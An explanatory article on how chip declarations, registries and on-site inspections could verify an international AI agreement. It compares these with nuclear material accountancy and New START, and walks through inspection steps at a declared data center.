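# Counting and Accounting for AI Chips at Declared Data Centers

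## What would an operator declare, and what would inspectors check?

Counting AI chips at declared data centers is a proposed way to verify an international agreement that limits AI development. Companies and governments would give an inspecting body a declaration listing the specialised processors they hold and where each one is, and inspectors would visit the sites to check the list against the chips in the racks. A declared data center is one whose operator or government has reported its existence and contents to the inspecting body. No such treaty is in force. The design comes from a small literature, mostly written since 2023, that borrows heavily from nuclear inspections and consists almost entirely of proposals.

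### The hardware in the racks

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI training and use. Nvidia's H100 is the unit of measurement in much of this literature. Google's TPUs and AMD's MI250 are also accelerators. Gaming graphics cards do similar arithmetic but exchange data with one another more slowly. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designs a system for monitoring large training runs through their chips. The system excludes gaming cards, partly to avoid policing personal computers.

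Operators install accelerators as parts of larger assemblies. In a common H100 server, eight accelerators share a baseboard. Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 design puts 72 in one rack. Two accelerators share a board with a general-purpose processor, two of these boards fill a compute tray (a flat server that slides in and out of the rack), and the rack holds eighteen compute trays (2 × 2 × 18 = 72). Separate switch trays link the accelerators so closely that a program can use the whole rack as one large machine. Each accelerator therefore has a specific location, given by its site, hall, rack, tray, board and position on the board.

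### Why the location of chips matters

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments can be confident no covert and dangerous AI development is happening if they can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for something permitted. Counting chips helps only with the first condition. A chip can be exactly where its owner declared it and still be running a forbidden program, so inspectors need other methods to check how it is being used.

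The number of chips determines how quickly an operator could complete a prohibited training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the race to superhuman AI. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). An H100 performs at most 989 trillion of these a second at 16-bit precision. At that rate, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the limit, and 1,000 would take twelve days. Real training runs are slower than the rated speed, but the proportion holds. Losing track of a dozen chips would therefore matter little, but inspectors who lost track of a few thousand could miss an entire prohibited training run.

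Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips over searching for data centers. There are tens of thousands of data centers, and only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips. Advances in distributed training, where separate sites work on one model together, will probably also let many modest data centers act as a single large one. Chip supply is easier to track because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart admit that a lost chip is hard to find again. It looks like any other computer equipment from a distance, and an unplugged chip in a warehouse doesn't give off radiation that a detector could pick up, as uranium does. The accounting therefore has to detect chips as they leave, because a later search may well fail.

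### Two questions for one visit

An inspector at a declared data center has to check whether every declared chip is present and whether any undeclared chips are there too. The clearest treatment is an appendix to Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, which describes how a treaty organisation could verify accounts of AI chips using methods with close parallels in nuclear arms control. Baker proposes a separate type of inspection for each question. In a "diversion detection inspection", inspectors pick identifiers at random from the declared list, the operator gives them access to those chips, and they check that each one is there. Diversion means moving declared chips to an undeclared place or use. In an "undeclared item inspection", inspectors count the chips in the server rooms and read the identifiers on some of them to see whether they are on the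 list.

If an operator declares ten NVL72 racks, or 720 accelerators, and then ships one rack's worth to a secret site, inspectors who pick chips from the list have a fair chance of picking one that is missing. If the operator instead adds an undeclared eleventh rack, those inspectors will find every chip they look for, because the extra chips aren't on the list. To detect them, inspectors have to pick chips on the data center floor and check them against the list. If the operator replaces 72 declared accelerators with 72 undeclared ones, the count is still 720. Only the identifiers can reveal the swap, whether inspectors start from the list or the floor.

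This is why inspectors should both count the chips and check their identities. Scher and Thiergart's version of the physical inspection uses identifiers to establish that the right chips are present and a count to make sure none is missing.

The search for undeclared chips is the more intrusive of the two. Baker describes several ways an operator could hide them. The operator could put them among the declared chips in a server room, where inspectors would find them by counting chips and spot-checking identifiers. They could be in a part of the building that supposedly holds no chips, so inspectors would need to walk through those areas and perhaps leave cameras running there. They could also be in a secret room. For that case, Baker borrows a nuclear practice called design information verification, in which inspectors check a building's layout against its declared plans. Finally, staff could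 move the chips from room to room ahead of the inspectors, so some inspectors would have to stand at the exits and check whatever leaves.

When inspectors ask to see a particular chip on the list, an operator can avoid the check by claiming that it was shipped the day before. Baker suggests closing this loophole by requiring data centers and storage sites to keep every chip for a minimum period between receiving and shipping it, so that a chip on the list has to be available for inspection.

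Neither kind of visit covers chips in a building that nobody has declared. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) distinguish undeclared clusters inside known data centers from standalone clusters elsewhere. Inspectors with access to every room of a declared site can look for undeclared clusters there, but standalone clusters require intelligence work and control of the supply chain.

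### What to count

The natural unit to declare is the accelerator, since that is what an agreement would limit, but it is also the most laborious. A site with 100,000 accelerators in NVL72 racks would need 100,000 entries, against about 1,390 if the operator listed only racks. The accelerators sit under cooling plates, so an inspector would either need the tray pulled and taken apart to read a marking on the chip or have to trust an electronic readout. The agreement would also have to define "chip" carefully, because each accelerator in an NVL72 contains two pieces of silicon in one package, and a careless definition could double the count.

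Counting larger units takes less work, but inspectors can miss accelerators that have been removed or replaced. A board is convenient to record because it has its own serial number and comes out for repair in one piece, but it keeps that number even after a workshop removes or replaces one of its accelerators. A server is easy to slide out, and Shavit suggests taking servers to a neutral site if an operator would rather not have inspectors in the building. However, a half-empty server and a full one each count as one server. Racks are the quickest to count, but more accelerators can be missing from each one without changing the count. If an operator took one tray out of each of 1,000 NVL72 racks, 4,000 accelerators would be gone and the rack count would still be 1,000.

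The remaining option is to give up on objects and add up computing power. The US export-control measure, total processing performance (TPP), makes this possible across different models:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers multiplied)

The formula includes a factor of 2 because a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. For the H100, the first two terms come to 989, and 989 × 16 bits gives 15,824. Scher and colleagues call this amount one H100-equivalent and use it as a unit in their draft treaty. The draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of connected or co-located chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, which is the total for 16 H100s. It would prohibit covered clusters outside monitored facilities. A single NVL72 rack qualifies,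 as do three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building (24 chips). Two such servers are exactly at the limit, so they are not covered.

The draft sums capacity for a good reason. No clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and a rule about total capacity doesn't require one. But a sum is a weak unit for inspections, because an operator could replace 200 H100s with 400 chips of half the speed and report the same total, leaving the 200 H100s unaccounted for. The sum also reveals little about memory or the speed of the links between chips, so the draft needs its separate memory limit and a further test for bandwidth.

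A declaration can use different units for different purposes because the units nest. If it has one entry per accelerator, and each entry also names the board, tray and rack, inspectors can count all the racks in a hall, open some of them, and read the identifiers of individual accelerators in fewer still. Anyone who needs a total in H100-equivalents can calculate it from the same list. However, a list of racks or a performance total cannot be broken down into individual chips.

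### One entry in a declaration

An entry for a single accelerator in an NVL72 rack might look like this. The values are invented.

| Field | Example | What inspectors use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Nvidia Blackwell accelerator, GB200 NVL72 | Knowing what to look for; calculating performance |
| Accelerator identifier | A-7730-20418 | Confirming that this is the chip they asked for |
| Board identifier | B-115-09027 | Noticing a chip that has changed boards |
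| Tray (server) identifier | T-4471-0862 | Checking without taking the tray apart |
| Rack identifier | R-0097 | Quick counts of a whole hall |
| Position | Site 3, hall B, rack 97, tray 11, board 2, place 1 | Finding the chip |
| Status | In use (alternatives: spare, failed, away for repair, in transit) | Knowing whether it should be running, or there at all |
| Owner | Company X; operator: Company Y | Knowing who answers for it |
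| Date of arrival | 14 March 2027 | Updating the expected stock; applying a minimum stay |

Baker's hypothetical treaty would require states to report the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifier of each cutting-edge AI chip, and to keep those reports up to date. It would also require them to report the machines that make the chips. The declaration's fields for chip type, identifier and location come from this proposal, and the other fields are ones inspectors would need in order to use the list. Ownership needs its own field because a chip's owner and location can change independently. A cloud company may run accelerators that belong to somebody else, and Scher and Thiergart expect this to become more common under an agreement, since they want to gather chips into a small number of sites regardless of who owns them. The arrival date lets inspectors calculate the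 book inventory, which is the stock that should be present according to the records, and marks the start of Baker's minimum stay.

The entry has no field for what the chip is doing. Baker and colleagues separate declarations of ownership from declarations of use, which are much more sensitive. A full account of use would cover model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data and code, which are an AI company's most valuable property. A list of hardware would reveal much less to a competitor, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it could give an enemy a list of targets. They respond that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same risk.

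### The chip registry

Operators write their own declarations, and an operator that wants to hide chips will leave them out. Several of the proposals therefore add a chip registry, a central record of chips and their holders that is updated whenever a chip is made, moved, sold or destroyed. If the registry assigns a chip to an operator that hasn't declared it, inspectors can see the discrepancy before visiting a site.

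Shavit calls his version a chip-owner directory and starts it at the factory. When he wrote, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at 14 nanometres or finer, which efficient AI chips require, and he thought it relatively straightforward to establish total output by monitoring their production lines. Tracking gets harder after that, because the plants send wafers, discs of silicon that each hold many chips, to a more scattered set of firms that cut and package them. Each journey has to be secure and verifiable, and if a batch disappears, the most recent holder is responsible. When a finished chip reaches its final owner, the directory records its serial number under that owner's name, and later entries record resale or damage. Inspectors then make random physical checks to see whether the directory is still right. An operator who can present the chip with a requested serial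 number also shows that it has not been quietly sold.

Baker's proposal also restricts data-center-quality AI chips to production plants, data centers, storage sites and facilities that destroy old chips, with limited time allowed for transit between them. This makes the registry much easier to enforce, because a chip found anywhere else is a violation regardless of its paperwork. Scher and Thiergart's proposal requires owners and data center operators to register their chips with a central regulator, and every sale requires an update with the new owner and location.

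Baker and colleagues put less weight on a registry, which they treat as one possible way to report ownership. They consider declaring individual chips helpful but not strictly necessary. They do want a verified chain of custody, in which inspectors would check the locations and owners of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps with an exemption for people who hold only a few. This would probably require something close to a registry, since a random sample has to come from a list.

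A registry that starts tracking chips at the factory would miss every chip sold before it opened. In early 2023, Shavit put the number of these chips in the hundreds of thousands and warned that governments might be unable to find many of them. By late 2024, Scher and Thiergart put it in the millions and knew of no central system for tracking them.

Shavit envisions a consortium of governments keeping the record on everyone's behalf, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites for its members. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the job would go to a new technical body with a division for chip tracking. That body would sit under a council whose first members are the United States and China, each with a veto.

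### How feasible the proposers think it is

Baker's assessment is the most encouraging. He tentatively considers his system highly reliable, with at least five layers of defence against any serious attempt to use many AI chips at undeclared locations. He thinks inspections for missing chips, combined with other measures, could reach a detection probability of at least 90 percent. He presents the scheme as a demonstration that such accounts could be verified with methods states have accepted before, not as a policy suggestion. Much of his confidence rests on the nuclear record, but that record includes few tests of inspections against actual cheating. By his own account, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material, the amount that inspections aim to detect, from a facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards, perhaps because the inspections deterred them.

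He is also optimistic about cost. He roughly calculates that the direct cost of inspecting chips would be lower than that of nuclear inspections or similar to it, meaning less than ten times as much. In one comparison, he sets the IAEA's roughly 2,900 field inspections a year against an estimated 100 to 1,000 large data centers, only some of which would hold advanced AI chips. The number of sites depends a good deal on which data centers an agreement covers. Scher and Thiergart mention the option of registering every data center that draws more than one megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s, which would cover thousands or tens of thousands of sites.

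Of the group, only Scher and Thiergart grade each mechanism. They rate both the ownership and location registry and the physical inspection of chip identity and numbers "High" for feasibility, meaning that they know of no major technological hurdle, and estimate that each would take less than a year to design and implement. They assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, an assumption they call very optimistic, and they have low confidence in most of their estimates.

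These grades are also in tension with each other, because the inspection relies on unique identifiers, and elsewhere the same report calls basic serial numbers "not adversarially robust", meaning that they will not stand up to a determined cheat. The report allows one to three years for better-protected identifiers, such as a secret cryptographic key inside the chip. An inspection regime that started within a year would probably have to rely on ordinary serial numbers at first, with cameras and seals to make up for their weakness. That might be enough against a careless operator, but the report's assumed opponent is a state prepared to spend billions of dollars on evasion.

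Shavit presents a high-level design and a set of open problems, and says the design is not ready to build. The hard problems are mostly about proving what a chip has computed. He notes that chip buyers are mainly data center operators, who are well placed to report transfers and accommodate occasional inspections. Baker and colleagues make a similar division. They expect the technical layers of their scheme to remain open to circumvention until research advances substantially, and they formally place the chain of custody in one of those layers. But the research problems they single out concern network taps, power sensors, secure enclosures and code checking, not counting chips.

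Scher and colleagues say the obstacle to their agreement is that the political will for it does not yet exist. They believe it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now and gave inspectors continuing physical access to the chips in the early years. They describe their numerical limits, including the 16 H100-equivalents, as best guesses that need further study.

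## How does nuclear material accountancy work, and how much of it applies to chips?

Baker's optimism about inspecting chips comes largely from nuclear inspections, which the IAEA has carried out since 1962. The bookkeeping behind those inspections would transfer to chips with few changes, but most of the statistics would not, because they deal with errors in measuring powders and liquids, while chips can simply be counted. The nearest nuclear equivalent to a data center full of chips is a store of reactor fuel, where inspectors count numbered objects and expect to find all of them.

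### How the IAEA's accounts work

The operator of a nuclear plant keeps the accounts, its government reports them, and the IAEA checks them. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines each part of this system.

The operator first divides the plant into material balance areas, drawn so that it can determine how much material crosses each area's boundary and how much is inside. A fuel factory might have one area for the powder it is processing and another for finished fuel. If a step in the process is commercially sensitive, the government can ask for a special area around it, so that inspectors can concentrate on what enters and leaves.

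The operator then records every movement of material in a ledger, with a code for the type of change. The codes cover shipments, receipts, imports, exports, material that a reactor has turned into other elements, measured amounts thrown away, and accidental loss or theft. The government passes these entries on to the IAEA in inventory change reports. An operator that finds a mistake has to enter a correction that identifies the original entry, so both stay on record.

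Usually once a year, the operator closes the books and takes a physical inventory. The inventory lists every item actually present in each area, and the government sends the IAEA a summary. This closing inventory becomes the opening inventory for the next period.

The inspectors come at the same time or soon afterwards. They compare the operator's records with the government's reports and bring the book inventory up to date. Then they sort the stock into groups of similar items, count the items, check their identities, and weigh or measure some of them. They may also send small samples to a laboratory. According to Baker, inspectors can take quick, rough measurements of many containers to catch an operator that has emptied a few of them, and precise measurements of a random sample to catch one that has taken a little from each.

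Staff at the IAEA's headquarters also match each reported shipment with a receipt at the other end, and they tell governments the results twice a year. This can expose problems that neither site's accounts would reveal alone. If material disappears on the way, for example, the sender can correctly record a shipment while the intended receiver correctly records nothing.

### Material unaccounted for

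At the end of each period, the accounts produce one number for each area, the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (opening inventory + increases − decreases) − closing inventory

The part in brackets is the book inventory. Suppose an area starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and ends with 118 kg. The book inventory is 120 kg, so the MUF is 2 kg. A negative MUF would mean that the operator had found more plutonium than the book inventory.

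Whether 2 kg matters depends on how well the operator measured the other four quantities. Each has a standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical measurement falls from the true value. If the four errors are independent, they combine like this:

σ(MUF) = √(σ²(opening) + σ²(increases) + σ²(decreases) + σ²(closing))

With a 1% error on each quantity, the four standard deviations are 1, 5, 4.8 and 1.18 kg, and the combined standard deviation is about 7.1 kg. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an honest operator would report a MUF more than 7.1 kg from zero in about one year out of three. A MUF of 2 kg is therefore within the expected measurement error, but it doesn't prove that all the material is there, because an error in the opposite direction could offset a real loss of several kilograms.

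Measurement errors may not be independent, although it is convenient to assume they are. If one scale weighs everything and always reads 1% high, its errors nearly cancel because they inflate both sides of the balance. But if only the instrument that measures receipts reads 1% high, and receipts are 500 kg a year, it adds 5 kg to the material unaccounted for (MUF) every year. Repeating the measurement on the same instrument doesn't reduce this error.

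### When the error is bigger than a bomb

The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg, the approximate amount at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This figure allows for losses during manufacture. Baker reports that critics consider the IAEA's significant quantities too high, perhaps by a factor of two to eight.

For a plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% when the operator closes the balance. This value reflects operating experience in the 1970s. A large commercial plant that processes 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, at roughly 1% plutonium, extracts about 8,000 kg of plutonium. The standard deviation of its annual balance is 1% of that, or about 80 kg, which is ten significant quantities.

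If inspectors want honest operators to trigger an alarm only 5% of the time, they have to set the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. If an operator removed 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%. It would reach 95% only if the operator removed about 263 kg, enough for 33 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

Balancing the accounts more often makes sudden thefts easier to detect. The same plant processes about 667 kg in a month, so a 1% measurement error is 6.7 kg. Someone who took 8 kg at once would face roughly a one in three chance of detection, ignoring the extra error from measuring what is inside the plant each month. But with twelve tests a year, each with a 5% false alarm rate, an honest operator would have an almost even chance of at least one false alarm. Taking the same 8 kg over a year, at two-thirds of a kilogram a month, would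 still be nearly undetectable.

The IAEA calls this tactic diversion into MUF. It is one reason accounts alone are not enough at such plants, so inspectors also use cameras, seals and checks on the building's design.

Material can also go missing from the accounts while it is still in the building. Some of it stays in pipes, filters and work areas after a plant shuts down, and operators mostly have to estimate this "hold-up" with models that are less accurate than ordinary measurements. The best-known case became public in 1994 at a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan. By the figures usually given, the discrepancy in the accounts had reached about 70 kg, or almost nine significant quantities. The operator took equipment apart and cleaned it, recovered most of the material, and had brought the discrepancy below 10 kg by late 1996. Nobody showed that any plutonium had left the plant, but for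 more than two years nobody could rule it out from the accounts.

### Fuel assemblies and installed chips

Other nuclear sites, including most reactors and fuel stores, hold their material as separate, identifiable objects. The IAEA calls these sites item facilities. A fuel assembly, for example, is a bundle of rods that stays in one piece as it moves through the reactor. Inspectors count the assemblies, check their identities, and use radiation measurements to confirm that they are what they appear to be. The expected MUF is exactly zero, and any other value indicates a problem, such as a bookkeeping mistake, that someone has to investigate.

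Installed accelerators belong in this group. Suppose a data center starts the year with 100 NVL72 racks, receives ten more and ships two. The book inventory is 7,776 accelerators. If a full count finds 7,774, two are missing, or about 0.03% of the stock. At the reprocessing plant, the same share would be roughly 2 kg, a fortieth of the standard deviation and too small to prompt an investigation. At the data center, each missing chip has its own number and history, so inspectors can ask where those two chips went and expect an answer. A technician may have replaced a board and forgotten to record it, or somebody may have taken the chips.

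People sometimes miscount, but a recount can correct the error, whereas a second measurement on a biased instrument would have the same bias. Inspectors who check only a sample of the chips face a different uncertainty, about the chips they did not check.

So an operator with installed chips can't hide a removal in the measurement error. That leaves the other methods in the IAEA's list of ways to conceal a diversion, and most of them work just as well with chips:

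- **Falsifying the records.** An operator can overstate what has left or understate what has arrived. If it reports 500 working accelerators as scrapped and sends them to a secret site, the book inventory and the physical inventory both fall by 500, and the MUF stays at zero.
- **Borrowing.** A site can bring in material from elsewhere for the duration of an inspection. Borrowed chips would fix the total, though they would have the wrong identifiers.
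- **Substitution.** The nuclear version is a dummy fuel assembly. The chip version could be a cheaper processor under the same cooling plate, or an empty board with a convincing label.

Inspectors at a data center should therefore focus on confirming that chips are genuine and that any the operator has written off went to their recorded destinations. At a reprocessing plant, by contrast, much of the effort goes into improving measurements.

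It also makes the MUF a poor summary for chips, because the MUF is a net figure in which one missing chip and one unregistered chip cancel out. Inspectors would do better to keep two lists, both of which should be empty: one of declared identifiers they could not find, and one of undeclared identifiers they found.

Data centers depart from the IAEA's definition of an item facility in one respect. The definition requires each item to remain intact while it is at the site, but technicians open servers all the time, so a count of trays is reliable only if the trays have unbroken seals. One solution would be to treat the repair workshop as a separate balance area and record each board when it enters and when it leaves. The data halls themselves would then stay close to the IAEA's definition.

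The size of the other areas involves a trade-off. If the whole campus is one area, staff can move racks between halls without reporting it, but they can also move racks ahead of the inspectors. If each hall is its own area, staff must report every move between halls, but a loss is easier to locate. At bulk plants, the IAEA ties the size of an area to the accuracy of its balance. Chips can in principle be counted exactly, so the choice for data centers would depend more on how often the operator moves hardware and how well it controls the doors.

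The IAEA lets a country group many minor locations into one "catch-all" area. A chip agreement could do the same for small holders, such as universities and small companies, instead of the outright exemption that Baker and colleagues consider.

### Yield and scrap at the factory

At the plants that make the chips, the uncertainty is closer to that of bulk nuclear material, because not all the chips on a wafer work. The share that do, known as the yield, differs between designs and usually improves as the plant gains experience. An inspector who counts the wafers going in may therefore still not know how many working chips should come out.

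Suppose a plant processes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 accelerators each, which makes 600,000 possible chips. It reports a yield of 60%, or 360,000 working chips. If the real yield is 63%, another 18,000 working chips appear in no record. An outsider would find it hard to challenge a reported yield that is off by three percentage points. At the H100's rated speed, 18,000 chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under sixteen hours.

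Nuclear accounts, like chip accounts, are weaker for rejected material, which makes it a good place to hide something valuable. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% or less at the main types of processing plant, but 4% in stores of scrap and 25% in stores of waste.

The resemblance is limited because plutonium in a waste drum is hard to measure, while a faulty chip can still be counted. Each chip has a fixed position on its wafer. If the plant numbers its wafers, it can account for all 60 positions on each one by presenting a working chip, a rejected chip or proof of destruction for each position. Inspectors would then know how many chips there are, but not which of them work. They could test some of the rejects, or the agreement could require the plant to destroy all of them under observation. Manufacturers may object, since they treat their yields as trade secrets. The IAEA's special balance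 areas for sensitive processes offer a partial solution, but anyone who counts both the wafers and the finished chips can work out the yield.

An agreement would also have to define which chips count as rejects. Manufacturers routinely switch off the faulty parts of a chip and sell it anyway, and the H100 ships with some of its processing units disabled. A chip that fails the test for one product may be good enough for another, or for a secret data center. The IAEA lets operators write off discarded material only if they have disposed of it in a way that makes it unsuitable for further nuclear use. A similar rule for chips would require manufacturers to crush or shred their rejects.

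Baker proposes several ways to detect a plant that under-reports its output. Inspectors could put instruments on the production machines, look for unexplained purchases of materials, and monitor everything that leaves the site. The United States and the Soviet Union used exit monitoring at three missile assembly plants, where each stationed about 30 monitors who lived nearby and checked whatever was large enough to contain a banned missile. But Baker notes that a later treaty dropped the practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. It also seems less promising for chips, since a briefcase could hold dozens of them. Accounting for every position on every wafer looks like the stronger check, and giving each chip its own identifier earlier would shorten the stage that relies on estimates.

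### New START and its numbered missiles

Item accountancy has another precedent in arms control. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. According to Baker, under this treaty and its predecessors, each country told the other where its missiles and bombers were and when it destroyed any. Each side then sent inspectors to check, with annual quotas of between 10 and 28 inspections per side.

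Serial numbers could reveal that a country had secretly swapped a missile for a substitute, and they could do the same for accelerators. Detailed declarations also made lying harder. Baker points out that if Russia reports how many missiles it has at each base, an inspection of one base can prove the report false. If it gave only a national total, inspectors would need to know about many bases to disprove it. For the same reason, a false chip declaration would be easier to disprove if it named a hall and a rack than if it gave only a company's total.

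Inspectors also counted warheads without learning how they were built, because the host could put soft covers over them. An inspector reading chip identifiers in a data center needs to know just as little about what the chips are computing.

The precedent is limited because missiles are easier to count than chips. Missiles are large, and the treaties restricted where they could be kept, so each side could often check the numbers independently by satellite. Accelerators are small, can be stored almost anywhere, and can't be seen by satellite when they are in a box. A single large data center can also hold over a hundred times as many accelerators as New START allowed missiles and bombers. Inspectors would therefore depend far more on random samples and electronic records.

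New START also shows that politics can stop a workable inspection system. Both sides suspended inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia later suspended its participation in the treaty during its invasion of Ukraine. The last extension the treaty permitted ran out in February 2026. The identifiers did not cause any of this, but inspectors can't check them without access to the sites.

### How far the comparison with uranium holds

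The usual argument for treating chips like nuclear material is that both are scarce physical ingredients of something otherwise hard to control. Baker notes that obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, and that designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case for chips. People can easily copy and share data, algorithms and trained models, but a chip is a physical object that only one owner can hold at a time.

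"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" gives four reasons why computing power suits regulation. Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Governments can also keep people from getting chips, computing power can be measured, and a few companies dominate key steps in the supply chain. The paper discusses several policies, including an international chip registry, but its coauthors disagree about which of them would be desirable.

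Chips compare well with uranium on supply chain, since Baker describes uranium sources and nuclear facilities as relatively decentralised. He also sees similarities between the two technologies. Both have commercial uses and involve companies as well as governments, and inspectors of either have to work around secrets that the host has good reason to protect.

Sastry and colleagues also write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". The first two claims are fair, but it is easier to verify the number of chips than how they are used, which weakens the comparison with nuclear material. Someone has to remove plutonium from a declared store to make a bomb with it, whereas an operator can misuse a chip without moving it. Perfect accounts would therefore rule out a larger share of the danger for nuclear material than for AI chips.

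Nuclear material also leaves traces. Baker notes that centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles, which inspectors can pick up with a cloth. He finds no obvious equivalent for AI.

The idea of a significant quantity is also awkward to apply to chips. Eight kilograms of plutonium corresponds roughly to one bomb, and making the bomb uses it up, whereas chips can be reused. At their rated speed, 100 H100s would take about four months to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, and then they could start another. The amount that matters is therefore the number of missing chips multiplied by how long they are missing.

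The IAEA bases its inspection schedule partly on how long a country would need to turn diverted material into bomb components. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. According to Baker, routine inspections typically take place every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Diverted chips need no conversion, so once someone has installed and powered them, the only delay is the training run, which would take about twelve days on 1,000 H100s. An annual inventory would come too late to prevent the run, even if it found every missing chip.

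Chips also age much faster than nuclear material. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a kilogram that inspectors lose track of will still be dangerous centuries from now. Chips wear out, and faster ones replace them within a few years. This could help an agreement, since old unregistered chips would gradually matter less. Baker suggests that a compulsory storage period could replace supervised destruction, because the chips would be unusable or obsolete by the end of it.

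That argument is weaker than it looks, because an old chip becomes obsolete only in comparison with newer ones. If an agreement prohibits runs above a fixed limit of 10²⁴ operations, an H100 that still works in ten years will reach that limit as quickly as it would today. Also, if the agreement slowed the arrival of new chips, the old ones would stay competitive for longer.

Technical progress can also lower the significant quantity for chips. Each accelerator in an NVL72 rack has roughly two and a half times the rated 16-bit speed of an H100, so inspectors whose checks were designed to detect the loss of 1,000 H100s would need to detect the loss of about 400 of the newer chips. Better algorithms could lower the number further by getting more out of the same hardware. Sastry and colleagues list progress in both hardware and algorithms among the problems for this kind of regulation, and they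 recommend periodically reviewing which technologies to control. The significant quantity for chips would also need periodic review.

The nuclear comparison is most useful for the bookkeeping and for the point that a scarce physical input is worth tracking. It is a poor guide to how many missing chips should cause alarm, or how quickly.

### The record at declared sites

Baker reports a clean record for facilities under comprehensive safeguards across about 50 years and dozens of countries. He infers this from a search of a wide range of material on the relevant cases, which found no mention of an attempt to divert a significant quantity. Those sources would also not mention a diversion that nobody discovered, though he gives reasons to doubt that many such secrets exist. For example, new governments sometimes reveal what their predecessors did.

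Small amounts of material reportedly went missing from inspected facilities in Yugoslavia and South Korea, far less than the system aims to detect. Yugoslavia and Iraq also planned larger diversions. Yugoslavia cancelled its weapons program first. After invading Kuwait, Iraq intended to take uranium from an inspected reactor, but it gave up when bombing by the American-led coalition happened to destroy other equipment it needed. Inspections did not stop either plan. More recently, the IAEA found undeclared nuclear material in Iran, but Baker found no public evidence that it came from a declared facility.

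The IAEA designs its inspections to aim for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear materials. We can't calculate an actual detection rate from the record because there are no known diversion attempts.

The record suggests that inspections deter. According to a study that Baker cites, seven countries pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states. All of them had some reason to want the material at their declared sites, and none is known to have taken enough for a bomb. But most had another option. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities, which the inspections of that period were not designed to find. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the restraint at declared sites was due to inspections and how much was due to the easier route.

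The balance between those two routes could differ for chips. A secret nuclear program needs specialised plants that take years to build, while a secret data center needs a building, power, cooling and a supply of chips. If a government can get chips from an unmonitored source, it has little reason to risk taking them from a site where inspectors count them. Declared data centers could then have the same clean record as declared nuclear sites, even if inspections at the data centers were ineffective.

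## How would inspectors match the chips in the racks to the declared list?

Inspectors at a declared site would work much as auditors do when they check warehouse stock. Nobody has carried out such an inspection under an AI treaty, but one can infer the steps from Baker's appendix, auditing standards and the checks on exported chips that Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

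### Freezing the list

Baker suggests that inspections should often come at short notice and at random times to make a cover-up harder. When the notice arrives, the operator would stop moving chips and send the inspectors its list as it stood at a fixed hour. Avellar and Grunewald would also ask for a rack map, the shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. They are writing about US export controls, where the inspectors would be government officials or accredited private auditors, but treaty inspectors would need much the same documents.

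The operator has to hand over the list before it learns which chips the inspectors want to see, or it could mark the missing ones as shipped. Baker compares his minimum holding period to the IAEA's "mailbox declarations", in which a plant files its entries in advance and can't revise them once inspectors arrive. Under *ISA 501*, an international auditing standard, auditors similarly consider how a company controls movements of stock between areas, and what it ships and receives around the cutoff date. If a pallet moves during a count, the counters may include it twice or miss it.

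A large data center can't stop all repairs for several days. Technicians could instead take failed boards to a bench inside the building, where an inspector would read their identifiers before anything left. New deliveries could wait in a separate room until the count was over.

### Walking the site and counting the racks

The inspectors would then walk through the building with the floor plan to look for hidden rooms and equipment. Baker suggests using instruments that can detect chips, and simple video or audio recorders that would pick up construction work between visits. The inspectors could also follow pipes and cables, since an ordinary storeroom doesn't need chilled water or a heavy power supply.

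Next, they would count every rack. If it takes a minute to read a rack's number and see that all its compute trays are in place, four inspectors could count the 1,390 NVL72 racks of a 100,000-accelerator site in about six hours. Some trays may be partly empty, so they would then have to check individual identifiers.

### Testing in both directions

The inspectors would choose those identifiers at random, after the operator has frozen the list. They should reveal each choice only when they are ready to walk to the rack, so that staff have minutes rather than hours to react. The number of identifiers they need to check depends on the size of the loss they want to detect.

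Inspectors draw part of the sample from the list to find missing chips, as in Baker's "diversion detection inspection". They draw the rest from the floor to find chips that the operator never declared, as in his "undeclared item inspection". For the floor sample, inspectors should choose positions in the racks they counted themselves, because the operator's map would leave out an undeclared rack.

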